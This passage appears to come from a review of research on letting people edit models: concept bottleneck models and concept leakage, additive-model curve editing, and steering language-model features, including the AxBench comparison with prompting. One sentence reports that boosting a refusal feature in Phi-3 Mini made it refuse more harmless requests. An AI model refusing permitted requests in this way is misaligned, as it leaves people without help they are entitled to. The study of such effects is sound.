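On average, editing helped when there were 500 examples for training and development combined, had no clear effect with 1,000, and did harm with 5,000. These average effects were small, and with so many runs even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The practitioners also had 500 reviews, and their edits didn't help, so a small dataset doesn't guarantee an improvement.

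The pattern nevertheless fits the other studies. Das and colleagues' participants helped classifiers that had only 24 labelled messages, and Waern's users improved poor profiles but not good ones. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) examines models that let people correct the concepts behind a prediction. It reports that non-experts' corrections increased accuracy only when the model was inaccurate, though it draws no firm conclusion.

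The kind of edit also matters. Once someone deletes a feature, no amount of training data can bring it back. Raghavan and colleagues, and Daee and colleagues, instead treated people's answers as hints that the model could weigh against its training data. Wu and colleagues recommend this approach and suggest that systems could revisit edits that conflict. They also found that the amount of data affected the final score much more than editing did, so labelling more examples may be a better use of people's time.

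### Whether seeing the weights helps people catch mistakes

People who want to correct a model first have to notice that it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) found that showing people the weights made this harder. In a series of experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two features or eight. Some participants could see the formula's weights, and others saw only its predictions.

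People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature formula were better at predicting its output for a new apartment. But seeing the coefficients didn't make people follow the formula more closely when this would have helped them, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers gave people too much to take in.

These participants adjusted their own estimates but could not edit the formula, so the experiments don't show how they would have edited it. The experiments do show that understanding a formula and noticing its mistakes are different skills that need to be tested separately.

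### Newer experiments with rules and factors

More recent studies use other kinds of readable model instead of lists of words. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) had 43 people work with decision trees, which classify cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The trees predicted income, house prices and heart disease from four or five features. One group could only read the tree, another could edit it by hand, and a third could also ask the software for improvements.

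The researchers divided each dataset into two parts with different patterns. They trained the model on one part and gave participants a guideline describing the other, so that the participants' knowledge would conflict with the model's training data. The table shows the model's average accuracy on test cases from each part.

| Test cases | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with software help |
|---|---|---|---|
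| Like the model's training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Like the data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

Editing made the model worse at its original task and apparently better at the one the participants had learned about, although the overall difference between the groups in the second row was not statistically significant. Whether such edits are corrections depends on the kind of case the model will face. If a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data and its doctors know how, their edits could be valuable, but the same edits will do harm if the doctors are wrong about the difference.

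People who had edited the tree were also better at predicting its answers. For house prices, they were right 82.5% of the time before looking at the explanation, compared with 61.6% for people who could only read it. But people can easily predict a model that follows their own rules, even if those rules make it less accurate. In an earlier study by the same researchers, most of the 14 participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic."

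Chen and colleagues also estimated that someone would need about 16 minutes to label enough heart disease cases to match what participants achieved in 3.4 minutes of editing with software help. The comparison gave editing an advantage, since the participants started with a guideline that already summarised the pattern, while the labelling method had to recover it from individual cases. This weakens the apparent conflict with Wu and colleagues' advice to label more data.

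*IDEA* (2026) describes a system that makes decisions with a formula that gives a weight to each of several named factors. The researchers collected 100 cases that the system had got wrong and asked experts to set the weights of irrelevant factors to zero or add missing factors. These edits corrected 38 of the 100 errors. When the researchers instead gave equivalent advice in words to a language model that reasoned step by step, the model corrected only 12.

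This is good evidence that changing a weight can be a more reliable way to give an instruction than describing the change in words. It is weaker evidence that the edits improved the system, because the test included only cases the system had already got wrong. Suppose a system gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. An edit that fixes 38% of the 200 errors but spoils 10% of the right answers would gain 76 correct answers and lose 80, leaving the system slightly worse than before.

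## Models built so that people can correct their concepts

The people who edited words in a classifier could read every feature, but they often couldn't tell how changing a feature's weight would affect the results. Some researchers therefore build models around concepts that people already use, such as the colour of a bird's wing or a bone spur on an X-ray, and let people correct the model's prediction for each concept. A person can see whether the wing in a photograph is red without knowing how much weight the model should give that concept.

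### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes each prediction in two stages. The first stage, g, turns an input x into a value for each concept on a fixed list, usually between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The second stage, f, receives only these values and predicts the answer:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models from ordinary networks by giving one layer exactly one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept. This requires training data with the correct concept values c as well as the correct answers y. One method trains both stages together. For each training example, it tries to reduce

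L(ŷ, y) + λ Σⱼ L(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

where L measures the size of an error and λ sets how much errors in the concepts count compared with errors in the answer. Another method trains the stages separately, so that the second stage learns from the correct concept values instead of the first stage's estimates.

Koh and colleagues tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. On the X-rays, using concepts did not reduce accuracy. The typical error in grading arthritis from 0 to 3 was 0.418 with joint training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Accuracy did fall on the bird photographs, where the ordinary network misidentified the species in 17.5% of cases, the jointly trained model in 19.9% and the separately trained one in 24.0%.

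To test corrections, the researchers had a program replace the model's concept values with the correct ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also improved substantially, but only after several corrections. The separately trained models benefited most, because their second stage had been trained on correct values. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic, since a person would sometimes misjudge a concept.

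### Correcting one case or every case

Correcting a concept's value affects one prediction, while changing its coefficient in the second stage affects all of them. Suppose a model tells red-winged blackbirds from crows with the formula

score = 3 × red-patch + 2 × slim-beak

and answers "blackbird" if the score is above 2.5. In one photograph, a blackbird's red patch is in shadow, so the first stage gives red-patch a value of 0.1 and slim-beak a value of 0.9. The score is 2.1, and the model answers "crow". A person could set red-patch to 1 for this photograph or raise the coefficient of slim-beak from 2 to 3. The second row of the table shows a crow whose beak looks slim from the front, with values of 0 and 0.9.

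| Photograph | Original score | Red-patch corrected in the first photograph | Slim-beak coefficient raised to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird in shadow | 2.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Crow seen from the front | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Both edits make the model label the blackbird correctly, but the new coefficient also makes it label the crow a blackbird. The person would need a held-out test to judge the new coefficient. They only need to recognise a red patch to correct the value, but they will have to do it again for the next blackbird in shadow.

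*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a system that stores people's corrections in a memory and reuses them when a new input resembles an earlier mistake. This saves people work, but a correction could do harm if the system reuses it on an input that only looks similar.

### How a correct edit can make the answer worse

A concept value between 0 and 1 can carry more information than whether the concept is present. Suppose two species of seabird both have hooked beaks and differ only in tail colour, which isn't on the list of concepts. During joint training, the first stage might learn to give hooked-beak a value of 0.9 for the white-tailed species and 0.6 for the dark-tailed one. If any value above 0.5 counts as "present", the model labels every beak correctly, and its second stage can tell the species apart from the difference in values. But a person who sees 0.6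 beside an obviously hooked beak will set it to 1, and this correct edit will make the model misidentify the dark-tailed bird as the white-tailed species.

Researchers call this concept leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always 0 and a classifier using the correct values could only guess. A classifier using the model's estimated values was right 69% of the time, because the estimates reflected how much each digit resembled a four or a five and so contained some information about which digit it was. The first stage had never been trained to tell odd from even, so training the stages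 one after the other doesn't prevent leakage.

In medicine, leakage could make a sensible correction dangerous. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will unknowingly change the information about spread too.

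Ordinary accuracy scores may not reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both got almost every concept and answer right. When the researchers replaced the concept values with the correct ones, the λ = 0.1 model still matched the best accuracy possible for its second stage, but the λ = 0.01 model fell 67 percentage points below it.

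### Tests for leakage

The most direct test is to correct every concept and see whether the model's accuracy rises. Parisini and colleagues consider a drop in accuracy clear evidence of leakage in a basic concept bottleneck model, but a rise doesn't rule leakage out. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a control for whether the concepts' names matter. It compares raising the values of the concepts present in an image with raising the values of the same number of mismatched concepts. The benefit depended on raising the concepts that were present.

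Other tests don't require any corrections. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the model's accuracy with the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the correct concept values:

leakage = max(0, model's accuracy − best accuracy from correct concepts)

For Mahinpei and colleagues' digits, this gives 69% − 50% = 19 percentage points. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) focuses on the concepts least related to the answer. Its method compares a classifier trained on the correct values of these concepts with one trained on the model's values, and a better score for the second suggests leakage. In its example, a model that predicts a person's sex encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

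Parisini and colleagues give each concept its own score:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I measures how much of that uncertainty knowing the concept's value removes. If the correct value for "hooked beak" removes 20% of the uncertainty about a bird's species and the model's value removes 50%, the score is 0.3. An interface could use the score to warn people which concepts are risky to edit. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the average score and the accuracy lost after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score helps predict that loss but doesn't replace a test with actual corrections. A second score measures how much each concept's value reveals about the other concepts.

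*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used attribution methods to look for the part of the input that each concept relied on, and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This is concerning, but attribution methods can mislead.

### Whether to remove leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage. The seabird model would then get a 1 for both species and lose its hidden signal. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), accuracy on tasks with deliberately uninformative concepts fell to about 50% after rounding, as it should. But rounding may not be enough when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the input.

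Parisini and colleagues recommend checking first whether the correct concept values are enough to predict the answer. When they removed a significant fraction of the concepts, leakage increased in 14 of 15 kinds of model. They conclude that developers shouldn't use a concept-based model for the task if they can't add the missing concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, considers this impractical because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A strict bottleneck would make many models too inaccurate to use, and a person looking at the concepts still couldn't see everything that matters to the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and proposes training models to answer well when every concept has its correct value. The second stage then learns to use the leaked information in a way that still works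 after a person corrects the concepts.

People rarely correct every concept, however. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage and still get much worse after a correction. They also trained bird models with 50 named concepts and some extra unnamed values, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Even with Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, the average error rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2% of the orders.

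Verghese and colleagues added a penalty to the training for each correction that makes the answer worse:

penalty = max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

This reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4%. The average size of the worst increase in error, already small, fell by 93%. Accuracy without corrections was 78.1%, about the same as the 77.9% for a model trained with neither remedy. Developers can therefore make corrections safer with almost no loss of accuracy, although about half the sequences still contained a harmful step. The experiments also tested only corrections that were right.

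### Corrections by real people

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study with real people. It randomly assigned 705 people to different kinds of help from a model. In one experiment, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". The models had only six concepts each and were right about eight of the ten items each person saw. The table shows how often participants' own answers were correct.

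| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. But being able to edit the concepts added almost nothing on average, partly because about a third of those who could edit them never did.

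In the sparrow task, participants were right more often on items where they edited a concept (88%) than on the rest (79%). Leaving out people who never edited raised the accuracy of the group that could edit to 86%, significantly higher than that of people who saw only the model's answer. The people who chose to edit may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out people who never edited made no difference in the email task. The comparison between the full, randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence, and it doesn't show a benefit from editing.

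The results may differ between the tasks because it is easier to judge whether a sparrow's chest is striped than whether an email creates time pressure. Participants changed 33% of the model's wrong concept values and 5% of its right ones for sparrows, compared with 22% and 9% for emails.

Experts have not done clearly better. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model. Seven of them made a total of 93 edits, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The edits generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. The researchers suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than the clinicians did. Clinicians who made edits were right 78.6% of the time and those who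 didn't were right 78.0% of the time, but the sample is too small to tell whether editing helped them.

Correcting concepts also works less well when people make mistakes or are unsure. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a bird-identification model trained on clean concept labels reached 99.8% accuracy when a program corrected every concept. A model trained with 40% noise in its labels was less accurate, even with every concept corrected, than the clean model was with no corrections, and small errors in the corrections markedly reduced accuracy further. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) found that models that had not learned from uncertain labels handled corrections poorly when people were unsure. An interface that only lets people choose "present" or "absent" would hide their uncertainty without solving this problem.

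### Redrawing a curve in an additive model

Doctors sometimes know that a model is wrong about a whole group of patients, not just one. An additive model lets them correct such a mistake directly, because its prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each feature here is an input variable, such as age, with a curve that sets how much each value adds to the model's total. The curve for age can be flat up to 60 and steep after 80, whereas a fixed coefficient would add the same amount for every extra year. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model converts the total into a probability. A person can read a feature's whole contribution from its curve, and can change that curve without changing the others.

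*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for redrawing these curves. In its main example, doctors edit a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. They expect the risk to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87, so they select that part of the curve and replace it with a smooth slope. If the curve adds 0.3 to the score at 81 and 0.6 at 87, a straight line would add 0.45 at 84. The edit affects every patient in this age range, so the tool shows who these patients are and how the model's performance changes. It also keeps a history in which doctors can explain and undo their edits.

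Showing a performance score while people edit a curve can encourage them to overfit by hand, so the edited curve still needs to be tested on held-out data. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a longer paper on GAM Changer, presents two editing examples and an evaluation with seven data scientists, who found the tool easy to use and suited to their work. Their opinions don't show whether edits make predictions more accurate for new patients.

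People also have to read the curves correctly before they redraw them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about two popular tools, one that displays additive models and another, SHAP, that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cited several studies with similar findings among both practitioners and ordinary users. Doctors' knowledge of pneumonia doesn't necessarily help them read a chart of a model.

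### Adding human concepts to a trained network

Concept bottleneck models and additive models require developers to choose the features in advance. In *FIND* (2020), Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni instead let people review the features that a text classifier has already learned. The system draws a word cloud for each feature, and people say which class the words suggest. If a feature's cloud contains mostly words of praise but the feature counts towards "negative review", people can switch the feature off.

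The classifier's final layer has a table of weights, W, connecting each feature to each class. FIND multiplies every entry by the matching entry in a second table, Q, which starts with a 1 in every position. Switching off a feature sets its column in Q to 0. The system then retrains the final layer on the original data, keeping the switched-off features at zero. In the researchers' experiments, people used FIND to improve classifiers trained on flawed data, such as biased datasets. But retraining can give more weight to other features that carry the same bias, as with the postcodes and neighbourhoods. A word cloud can also be incomplete, like any other feature label.

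More recent work adds named concepts to sparse autoencoders. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) began with a 65,536-feature autoencoder for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They scored how well each feature matched a named concept and how well it could steer a second model that describes images. For the steering score, they gave the second model a blank white image, turned up one feature and compared its one-word description with the feature's label.

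Only about 19% of the features scored above average on both measures, though Kulkarni and colleagues got 29% with a less demanding cut-off for steering. The dictionary also lacked many concepts that people might want to use, including 27–45% of those in two lists based on the autoencoder's own training images.

Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the features with the lowest combined scores and added new ones for concepts on a user's list. They trained the new features to match their names, to steer effectively and to help reconstruct CLIP's activations. Averaged across the models they tested, the match between features and concepts improved by 32.1% and steering by 14.5%. Part of the improvement comes from deleting the lowest-scoring features, which raises the average even if the remaining ones stay the same. The new features steered better than the deleted ones but worse than the original features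 the researchers kept.

When CLIP classified photographs using the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, it was slightly less accurate with the new features (73.78%) than with the original autoencoder (74.07%). The researchers didn't test whether people could use the new features to correct mistakes. A concept that steers one model may also have little effect on another. Across 1,329 concepts, steering scores in the model that describes images had a correlation of only 0.06 with scores in a model that generates images.

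## Turning features up or down inside a language model

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. It works on an ordinary language model after training, whereas developers have to build a concept bottleneck model specially so that people can edit it. Steering experiments are therefore the most direct test of the fourth premise, that changing a feature changes what its label describes and little else.

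### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

The simpler way to steer is to add a multiple of a direction v to the activation vector h, usually the running vector after one chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The steering strength α turns the feature up when it is positive and down when it is negative. The direction can come from a probe, an autoencoder, or from the difference between a model's average activations on texts with and without a concept.

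Clamping sets an autoencoder feature to a chosen value c, whatever its strength f was before:

h′ = h + (c − f)d

The vector d is the feature's direction in the decoder. If the feature's activation f is 3 and the clamped value c is 6, clamping adds 3d. If the text has already raised f to 8, clamping to 6 subtracts 2d, whereas adding a fixed positive multiple of d would raise the feature further.

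In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) break clamping into steps. The autoencoder produces its reconstruction ĥ, and the software records the error e = h − ĥ. The software then replaces f with c, which changes the reconstruction to ĥ + (c − f)d, and adds e back. The result is h + (c − f)d, so the edit preserves the part of h that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (SAE means sparse autoencoder), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) leave out the last step and pass the edited reconstruction straight to the rest of the model. By their formula, the model loses e even when the steering strength is zero.

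### How one edit changes other features

Suppose the activation vector has only two entries, h = (3, 4), and we want to turn up a feature with direction d = (1, 0). Its strength is 3, and we clamp it to 6:

h′ = (3, 4) + (6 − 3)(1, 0) = (6, 4)

The edit leaves the second entry at 4, but it can still change other features. Suppose another feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The reading along that direction was 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0, and it is now 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8, an unintended increase of 1.8.

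If both directions have length 1, the change in the second reading is

side effect = (c − f) × cosine between the two directions

In the example, the side effect is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. It would be zero only if the directions were perpendicular. If models represent more features than they have dimensions, the features can't all be perpendicular, though most overlaps may be small. With a cosine of 0.02, a push of 3 changes the other reading by only 0.06, which may make no difference to later layers, but a push of 300 changes it by 6 and changes the readings of all other features with the same overlap by similar amounts.

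This calculation covers only the edited layer. A feature can also affect features in later layers, as in the graph that led from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Someone who turns up "Texas" might welcome more mentions of Austin or consider them a side effect, so testers of the fourth premise have to specify in advance which changes are intended.

### Golden Gate Claude and the study of social bias

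For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic offered an online version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had turned up a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot, known as Golden Gate Claude, brought up the bridge in answers on all sorts of subjects. The demonstration showed that a single feature could control what a model wrote about, but not that people could make a targeted correction, because the change also affected answers to unrelated questions.

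Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports a more systematic test on the same model. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and politics and tried nine strengths between −20 and 20. At strengths from −5 to 5, the model did almost as well as usual on two multiple-choice tests, one on general knowledge and one on medical research. Accuracy fell sharply outside this range, which the researchers call the "sweet spot".

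Even within the range, some features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Moving a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's score for gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%. Someone who turned the feature up to make the model more careful about gender would have made it more biased by this measure. Anthropic notes that the automated labels describe the topic of the text that activates a feature, not the direction in which the feature will move the model's answers.

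Political features had similar side effects. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature labelled as about immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%.

The most encouraging results came from two features labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" and "Multiple perspectives and balance". Turning up either one tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. Turning up the balance feature to a strength of 5 reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without lowering accuracy on the bias questions, but the overall bias score fell by only about 3%.

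The study covered 29 features out of millions, and the scores were noisy because the researchers took only ten samples for each question. They also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how it understood the question. In a preliminary comparison, written instructions had side effects comparable to those of steering. Some of the political side effects may therefore come from associations the model learned between opinions, which a cleaner feature would not remove.

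In the same year, O'Brien and colleagues found that turning up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

Steering does not necessarily work in the range where the model keeps its abilities. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that a feature with no effect would also leave the test scores intact. The paper, published in January 2026, repeats Anthropic's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with public autoencoders for all 32 layers.

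The basic method worked. The unsteered model completed "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita". With a coffee feature in layer 18 at a strength of 2, it wrote about coffee instead. But the researchers found that success depended heavily on the settings:

- **Layer.** Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering late ones had little effect. Middle layers offered the best compromise.
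- **Strength.** At a strength of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. Only at 2 did the model choose tennis. Another coffee feature produced coffee at 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down.
- **Context.** A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was not active on the word "coffee" alone. It was active after phrases such as "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

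Some features had no visible effect below a strength of 10, so the same slider setting can affect two features very differently. Strengths from different studies aren't comparable either, because some researchers multiply a feature's highest recorded activation, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to values between 100 and 575.

Steering also showed that some labels were wrong. Turning down a feature labelled "references to coffee" made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral, because the feature responded to the letters "coff". Another feature's label mentioned hazards and influential experiences, but turning it down also removed the word "exposure" from a passage about photography.

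These examples show that failures are easy to find, but not how common they are. The researchers say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that a few obvious failures are enough to rule out a method for safety-critical work, which is reasonable. But someone choosing a feature for a less important task would still want to know the failure rate.

Arad and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why the layer matters. They distinguish input features, which mainly detect something in the text, from output features, which mainly affect the words the model writes. In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, the first half of the layers contained mostly input features and the last third mostly output features. Few features were strong in both roles.

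One input feature, in layer 8, responded to the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up very high, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". An output feature in layer 22 promoted the word "hair". At a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it wrote "hair" over and over.

This seems to conflict with the finding that late layers had little effect in Llama. The two studies used different models, autoencoders and measures. Arad and colleagues counted particular words, which late features can promote directly, while the Llama study measured whether the whole passage had changed as the feature's label suggested. Neither result gives a general rule for choosing a layer.

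Text becomes incoherent at high strengths for several reasons. Small overlaps with other features grow in proportion to the strength. Transformers also rescale the running vector to a standard length before each layer uses it. If that length is 1, the vector (3, 4) from the earlier example becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clamping the first feature to 30 gives (30, 4), which becomes about (0.99, 0.13). Although the edit changed only the first entry, the next layer receives only about a sixth as much of the second. The model's output also becomes part of its input, so one repeated word makes another repetition more likely.

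### Comparing steering with a written instruction

People can also ask a model to write about coffee, so steering is only useful as a control if it does something better than an instruction can. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. *AxBench* also tested LoRA, a common training method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional weights.

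The models answered ordinary requests, and a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept (C), whether it followed the request (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring. When they turned up an alcohol feature, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The ratings were 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. When they turned up a China feature, Gemma answered a question about visiting Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept but 0 for following the request, so its score was 0.

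On average, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA 0.615 and autoencoder features 0.165. No steering method did better than prompting. Weak steering often left the concept out, while strong steering made the answers worse in other ways.

Some objections to the benchmark favour steering. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers had trained the models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. That may be unfair to steering as a scientific method, but a person who wants a different answer can benefit from that training by prompting the model. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that the concepts came from autoencoder features and are often very narrow, and that the requests weren't designed to test particular concepts.

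Other problems may make steering look better than it is. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), the benchmark measures side effects only by fluency and instruction following. A steered model could give fluent, relevant answers with more factual errors or age bias without losing any points. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) recalculated scores with minimum ratings for fluency and instruction following. When the minimum was high, scores fell most for the methods with the strongest steering effects.

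The judge also makes mistakes. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a user asked for names for a video channel about applying to graduate school. With a dinosaur feature turned up, Gemma suggested names for a "dinosaur-themed YouTube channel", and the judge gave it full marks for following the request. The judge also wrongly marked a concept as absent when a feature labelled "training" produced a drawing of a house made out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth.

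### Whether better-chosen features close the gap

Arad and colleagues argue that autoencoders did badly in *AxBench* partly because many of the features were unsuitable for steering. To find suitable ones, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn up one feature. They then look at the 20 words that the feature's direction should promote. If the most likely of these words has probability p and rank r among the V words in the model's vocabulary, they calculate

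P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without it. A cut-off of 0.01 removes about 60% of features. The table shows *AxBench* scores for the larger Gemma model, and its last row uses a stricter cut-off of 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Best trained direction | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Autoencoder features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
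| Autoencoder features, new test without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, new test with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their scores were higher than the original ones even before they selected any features. Selection itself raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The final scores also leave out the features that failed the cut-off, so they don't show how well steering would work for someone who wanted one of those concepts. Even the selected features scored only about half as well as prompting.

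Jørgensen and Hansen focused on the labels. They matched features to tags using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored the predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is. After removing rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches.

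They then tried 20 strengths for each feature and measured performance on responses they hadn't used to choose the strength. On several forums, the features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to explain much of the improvement.

The claim that autoencoders match LoRA is less well supported, because the LoRA results came from the original concepts, which were often narrower. Prompting scored higher with the simple forum tags than with the original labels, so LoRA might have too. The method looks for tags that suit the available features, so it may not help someone who starts with a particular concept in mind. It also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

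Jørgensen and Hansen conclude that steering is still not fully competitive with prompting. They call it "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for testing labels than for products. If turning up a feature makes a model write about baseball, that supports the label "baseball" without relying on a particular collection of text.

Steering with several features might help when an autoencoder has split a concept across them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking only the features with the highest statistical scores did not work best. Features whose directions resembled a probe's direction often steered about as well, which suggests including them too.

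Steering can do better than prompting on some tasks. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used examples from the bias benchmark in Anthropic's study to make eight directions for different kinds of social bias, such as age and race. The tuned directions improved results on that benchmark by 12.8% on average, more than prompting did. On two other bias benchmarks the gains were 8.3% and 1%, so much of the benefit may not carry over to new kinds of question. The researchers made these directions from examples of the behaviour they wanted to change, not from an autoencoder's labelled features.

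### Whether readable features steer better

An interface with labelled sliders would be easier to trust if the features with the clearest meanings also gave the best control. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 90 autoencoders for three small language models. The autoencoders varied in design and in how many features were active for each token.

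To measure readability, the researchers ran a detection test on automated labels for 1,000 features from each autoencoder. For steering, they used 100 features from each autoencoder and the *AxBench* score. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The result was 0.298, which means that the more readable autoencoder also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

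The relationship was strongest, at 0.54, for autoencoders with about 50 active features per token. With 520 or more, it was slightly negative, but too weak to distinguish from zero. But Jørgensen and Hansen found that the number of active features made little difference to steering.

Wang and colleagues then looked for features with a large effect on the model's next word. They measured how spread out its predictions were over the k most likely words:

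C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

They preferred features that changed C the most, in either direction, when turned up. The table compares the average steering scores.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new method did best on all three models. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because the researchers tried several groups of features and kept the group that steered best for each autoencoder.

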